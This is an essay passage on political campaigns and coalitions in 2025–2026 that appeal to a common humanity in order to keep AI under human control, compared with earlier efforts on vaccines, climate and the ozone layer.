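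Self-interest as well as common humanity gave rich countries a reason to share Covid-19 vaccines. Campaigners told them that no one was safe until everyone was safe. Cem Çakmaklı and colleagues (2021) estimated that, if poorer countries remained unvaccinated, rich ones could bear up to 49 per cent of the world's economic losses through disrupted trade, even after vaccinating all their own citizens. But the benefits of sharing would have been spread across every trading nation, while a minister who gave doses away would have had to explain it to voters still waiting for theirs. The two reasons together were not enough to change the order in which people received vaccines.

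Some of this favouritism may have been justified. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues (2021) argued that a government could keep vaccines for its residents until deaths fell to the level of a bad flu season, but then had to share them. That principle allows loyalty both to one's country and to humanity. In practice, rich countries made most large donations when they already had more doses than they could use.

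Governments might behave the same way if they had to ration a defence against dangerous AI. Suppose one country developed a system that could detect and stop rogue AI, but the system needed so many chips that it could protect only a tenth of the world at first. Judging by the pandemic, the country would probably protect its own people and perhaps its allies, even if its leaders often spoke of humanity.

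Scientists sometimes did better than governments. In January 2020, the Chinese virologist Zhang Yongzhen and his Australian colleague Edward Holmes published the genome of the Covid-19 virus before the Chinese authorities had approved its release, which let laboratories everywhere start work on tests and vaccines. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory the next day. He took a risk for people he would never meet, but he did so as a member of a profession that expects such results to be shared.

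### Thinking as a species about the climate

Climate change persuaded the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty that people need to think of themselves as a species. In *The Climate of History* (2009), he wrote that historians had treated nature as a slow-moving background to human affairs. But humans have become a geological force by burning fossil fuels, and are changing the conditions their lives depend on. A history of capitalism could explain much of how this happened, but he thought it couldn't explain everything at stake, because humans need a certain range of temperatures under any economic system. He added that there were "no lifeboats here for the rich and the privileged", unlike in a financial crisis.

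Chakrabarty argued that people can infer that they are part of a species but never experience themselves as a species, so he did not expect this membership to feel like belonging to a nation. If he is right, an appeal to the species might convince people without moving them, which would be a problem for both premise 3 and premise 5.

*The Geology of Mankind?* (2014), by the Swedish scholars Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg, rejects the claim that humanity as a whole caused climate change. A small number of British manufacturers installed steam engines in their mills without consulting the rest of humanity. Malm and Hornborg cite figures from the early twenty-first century showing that the richest 7 per cent of people produced half of all carbon dioxide emissions, while the poorest 45 per cent produced 7 per cent. In their view, blaming "humanity" obscures who did most of the damage. They also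 expect the rich to have ways of escaping the harm, and point to the different fates of Black and white neighbourhoods in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina.

Chakrabarty later answered that if everyone had shared equally in the wealth from fossil fuels, the world would be fairer but the climate crisis would be worse. This is a good reason to think that justice alone won't solve the climate crisis. But it doesn't answer the complaint about responsibility, because a person can agree that the danger is shared and still ask why a farmer in Chad should pay as much to prevent it as an oil company.

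The diplomats who wrote the UN climate convention in 1992 tried to satisfy both sides. They called climate change a common concern of humankind, but gave countries "common but differentiated responsibilities", so that rich countries would have to act first. This helped bring poorer countries in, but it gave the United States, then the largest emitter, a reason to stay out of the agreement that followed. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that would limit America's emissions without also limiting those of developing countries. Negotiators produced the Kyoto Protocol later that year, and the United States never ratified it.

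Smaller coalitions have held together better. Since 1990, low-lying states in the Pacific, the Caribbean and the Indian Ocean have negotiated as the Alliance of Small Island States. They have different languages and histories but all stand to lose land to the sea, so they have roughly the kind of bond that Shelby recommends. They can take much of the credit for the 2015 Paris Agreement's goal of trying to limit warming to 1.5 degrees, though they had no way to make larger countries meet it.

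The most successful case is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limits the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Every member of the UN has since joined. Human fellow feeling probably had little to do with this. Countries in the treaty stopped trading the chemicals with those outside it, a fund paid the costs of poorer members, and manufacturers found substitutes. Joining was soon in countries' own interest, so the treaty didn't need much loyalty. Advanced AI would be much harder to give up than the gas in a spray can, but negotiators could still make joining an AI treaty worthwhile.

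### The superintelligence statement and the Pro-Human AI Declaration

Malm and Hornborg's complaint applies easily to AI. Saying that humanity is creating its own masters suggests that everyone decided to, when a few companies are doing most of the work. The best-known campaigns against uncontrolled AI have mostly avoided this mistake, because they attack the companies by name or description.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported it. The first people to sign included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, five Nobel laureates and the actor Stephen Fry. The statement is a clear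 case of unity around a cause, because the signers didn't have to agree on anything else, such as what makes humans special.

It is also a case of unity that required little sacrifice, since signing a statement is easy. In 2023 the institute had published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most advanced systems for at least six months. According to an AFP report in Dawn, more than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who then founded his own AI laboratory. By Sangiovanni's standard, a signature may show that someone shares a goal, but not that he will sacrifice anything for it.

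The Pro-Human AI Declaration of 4 March 2026 required more agreement. Participants wrote it over several workshops and then met in New Orleans to ratify it, according to the institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, a report reposted by the Institute for Family Studies, describes church leaders and conservative academics sitting next to trade unionists there, and progressives who had drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president sharing the room with Trump supporters. Bannon, Rice, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed the result. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* website also lists the democracy group Common Cause and the campaign group Pause AI.

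AFP counted 34 principles and the institute counts 33. They fall under five themes:

1. People should stay in control of AI.
2. No small group should gain too much power through it.
3. AI should not damage what people value in human life, such as childhood and family.
4. People should remain free to make their own choices.
5. AI companies should answer for the harm they cause.

The first theme is about machine domination, but the second and fifth are mainly about the people who own the machines. For example, the supporters want AI executives to be criminally liable if their products do certain kinds of serious harm. So in appealing to humanity, the supporters are not asking the warehouse workers to side with the firm. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, warned of power passing to "a handful of billionaires and their machines", which covers rule by the owners as well as rule by the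 machines.

The third theme relies more on a thick idea of humanity. The website Keep the Future Human has a list of principles that closely matches the published wording on children. According to the list, AI should not replace family, friendship, faith communities and local ties. Few people would object to that, but it could become divisive if the movement had to decide which families and faiths it meant. Supporters have so far avoided that question by directing their demands at companies.

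The proposed ban on legal personhood for AI draws the sharpest line between humans and machines. Someone can support it without any loyalty to the species, simply because a company might use a machine's legal personality to escape blame. But the ban also excludes people who oppose machine rule but think, with Salib and Goldstein, that giving AI systems some rights would make it less likely. Few people hold that view, so the coalition may lose little support at present. In the campaign's own polling, 83 per cent of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI.

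The campaigners sometimes appeal to Americans rather than to all of humanity. Aguirre described the movement as one of "ordinary Americans who are fighting for a human future", and Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies spoke of the good of the American worker. Rorty would have advised this narrower appeal, and it is sensible in a campaign for American laws. The separate Pro-Human AI Coalition, which Aguirre helped to found, has more than 50 member organisations on four continents and works with governments other than those of the United States and China. Its slogan is that big AI companies have lobbyists and humanity has a coalition, but humanity at large has not been asked to join, and most people have probably never heard of the coalition.

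### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

On 15 September 2026 the Future of Life Institute brought nearly 300 people to a ballroom in Washington for a "Pro-Human Assembly". According to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), the organisers wrote that "centering our common humanity" would create trust. Sanders, a socialist senator, spoke first, and Bannon followed immediately. Both attacked the leaders of the AI industry. Sanders said they were motivated by profit, and Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". As Schmitt might have expected, they agreed most about an enemy, but it was a human enemy rather than a machine one.

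Sanders and Bannon disagreed about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to send every Chinese national in an American laboratory back to China and, according to Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party. It would be hard to pursue both plans at once, since a treaty needs some trust between the two countries and mass expulsions would destroy it. The idea of a common humanity brought the two men to the same stage, but it didn't settle who belonged in their coalition.

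The other speakers had also come for different reasons. Curi (2026), in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*, lists an archbishop, two actors, a Republican senator and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic over safety fears. Coxon had therefore given up something for the cause, as Scholz requires. Megan Garcia, whose son had died by suicide after using a chatbot, wanted laws to protect children. She also warned that parents like her would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good law on children's safety. A coalition of causes has to expect this, because someone who joined to protect children has no obvious reason to stay for the sake of a treaty.

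### Humans First becomes America First

The group Humans First began with a name that included everyone. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, set up the group and lent it money. In March 2026 close to 75 New Yorkers met in a Manhattan church to hear its organisers, who came from both sides of American politics. Alexander McCoy had helped arrange events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, and Amy Kremer had co-founded Women for Trump. McCoy said he would rather "fight it out on other issues not under the tyranny of Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. People with his attitude can cooperate without liking one another, as long as they fear the machines more than they fear each other.

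A month later the partnership was over. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) quotes a press release in which Humans First, led by Kremer, described itself as "grassroots conservatives committed to fighting for an America First AI policy". Kremer told the newspaper that working together had been a great idea in theory, but that in reality left and right used different words and worked in completely different ways.

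Kremer didn't say that the two wings had disagreed about AI. If she is right, they shared a cause and still couldn't work together, so a shared cause isn't always enough. Shelby's conditions for solidarity include mutual trust as well as shared goals, and people who have spent ten years fighting each other may not trust each other much. But the change may have had a more practical reason. Republicans then controlled the White House and Congress, so a conservative group had a better chance of being heard.

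Another explanation, from critics on the right, is that Humans First was never a real movement. On the night of the Manhattan meeting, David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, shared an essay by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel that accused effective altruists of creating the group to make their ideas appealing to conservatives. The loan from the Center for AI Safety was real, and the Examiner traces some early funding to Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism. Kremer replies that the group was independent by the time she joined and that she has taken none of that money. The group's origins don't settle what its members believe, but the accusation shows how easily opponents can use an alliance's breadth to cast suspicion on it.

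Criticism came from the left as well. Spitfire News objected that a Humans First organiser had praised the AI plans of Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator who had suggested that her bill on children's online safety would protect children from becoming transgender. A transgender teenager asked to join Blackburn in a coalition based on shared humanity might fairly ask what the coalition would do for her.

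The group's next campaigns were conservative in style. In May, more than 60 allies of Trump signed its letter asking him to make the government test and approve the most powerful AI models before their release. The letter included the phrase "the protection of our people first", according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*. The signatories included a staff member of the Future of Life Institute and dozens of pastors and local activists, according to The Decoder's *MAGA aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. Within a month, Trump instead signed an order that lets companies voluntarily share new models with the government for up to 30 days before release, as The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI, some in MAGA world fret* reports.

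In July Humans First organised protests against data centres, which it hoped would give a voice to "grassroots Americans, particularly grassroots conservatives", according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). Schmad (2026) reported for Fox News that Green Party figures and activists close to the Democrats had helped with the protests. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026), a hostile commentary, treats this as proof of deceit and adds that several of the protests drew few people. But one of the organisers, a Green candidate for Congress, openly called data centres a "cross-partisan problem". It seems likelier that left-wing activists tolerated a conservative label because they also objected to the data centres.

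By October Humans First had an "America First AI Policy" that proposed export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). In November Kremer warned that foreign nationals in AI companies were a threat to national security, and said that America had to put its security first if it wanted to lead the world on AI (Mint, *AI national security threat*). The Justice Department had just charged a Saudi engineer with planting a recorder at OpenAI, so her fear of spies had some basis. But within eight months, a group that set out to speak for humans against machines wanted to keep some people away from American AI so that America could stay ahead.

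This is one small organisation, and other such alliances may not go the same way. Humans in Control (2026), which the researcher Vael Gates founded that January, still describes itself as cross-partisan. It asks members to accept a few principles, such as not building AI that people can't control, and it wants an international agreement that countries can verify. That aim makes it harder to turn against foreigners, because the group can't succeed without them. But it is building towards the 2028 election, so it probably hasn't faced its hardest test yet.

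### The Pope's encyclical

The Catholic Church already has more than a billion members in nearly every country, so a pope who appeals to humanity doesn't have to build a following from nothing. Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a letter of official teaching, to AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the rights of workers (Vatican, *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). In its opening, which Piro quotes in *Pope Leo's 'Magnifica humanitas'* (2026), Leo writes that humanity must choose between building a new Tower of Babel and building a city where it can live with God.

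The Pope bases his appeal on identity. He thinks humans share a dignity because God created them, a claim that neither Hull's biology nor Williams's philosophy would support. But he doesn't need machines as an enemy to make people aware of that dignity. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) denies that technology is "a force antagonistic to humanity". He adds that it is never neutral, because it takes on the character of the people who design, pay for, regulate and use it. He therefore criticizes people, especially the large technology companies, which he accuses of risking greater inequality and weaker democracies (Religion News Service, *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity*, 2026).

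An encyclical has no force in civil law, and many Catholics ignore papal teaching when it is inconvenient. *Rerum Novarum* still had large effects, because Catholics founded trade unions and political parties that took up its ideas over the following decades. They drew on a shared faith and on existing institutions such as parishes. If Leo XIV's letter has similar effects, they will probably take years to appear, which may be too slow given the pace of AI development.

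### The United States and China on human control

A coalition of nearly all humans would have to include both Americans and Chinese, so their governments' statements are the closest thing so far to a test of Reagan's prediction. In September 2026, Trump told the United Nations that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. That month, he and Xi agreed to set up a channel to discuss AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

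Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's state news agency gave a broader account, reporting that Xi said the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

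Xi and Joe Biden had already agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The agreement is useful even without verification, because an officer who knows that both presidents have endorsed the rule has an argument against breaking it. But it doesn't put Americans and Chinese on the same side. Each government wants its own people to control its machines, and an American general who orders an AI system to attack a Chinese ship satisfies the rule.

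The rivalry continued in the days around the meeting. Three days earlier, the United States had issued new rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips over the internet (Associated Press, *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI*, 2026). China was considering how to retaliate (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). On the day of the talks, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He may believe this sincerely, but the same reasoning could lead two governments that both fear AI to keep building it as fast as possible.

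### Declarations and laws

None of these appeals to humanity has yet produced a law that would prevent machine domination. At the assembly, Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence, but Congress has not passed it. In September, Republican senator Rand Paul blocked a more modest bill that would have required companies to install a kill switch for rogue AI. Trump instead had company leaders sign a voluntary 308-word safety pact, which he called "almost a constitution". The Associated Press' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders Cheer Trump AI Self-Regulation* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, called the pact "no substitute for hard law".

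States have passed binding laws with more limited aims. New York now requires AI developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars to register, publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed that law before the Pro-Human AI Declaration existed, so the declaration didn't cause it. New York also became the first state to halt the building of new data centres, after Hochul allied with a more left-wing state senator (Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026)). People who oppose a data centre often worry about electricity bills, water and noise, and shared humanity may play no part in their opposition.

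Teachers' unions got a commitment from Microsoft without any new law. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, told Axios about an agreement in which the company promised not to train AI on students' data and to tell teachers more about how its products work. The unions had a specific demand and dues-paying members who worked in schools that Microsoft wanted as customers. A movement on behalf of everyone has none of these advantages unless smaller groups bring them.

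The campaigns may still have made later laws more likely by persuading voters that AI matters. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an NBC exit poll for that month's elections, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice of candidates. The Democrats, who won both houses of Congress, then discussed creating a special committee on AI, but some of their incoming committee leaders were soon lobbying against it because it would have taken work away from their own committees.
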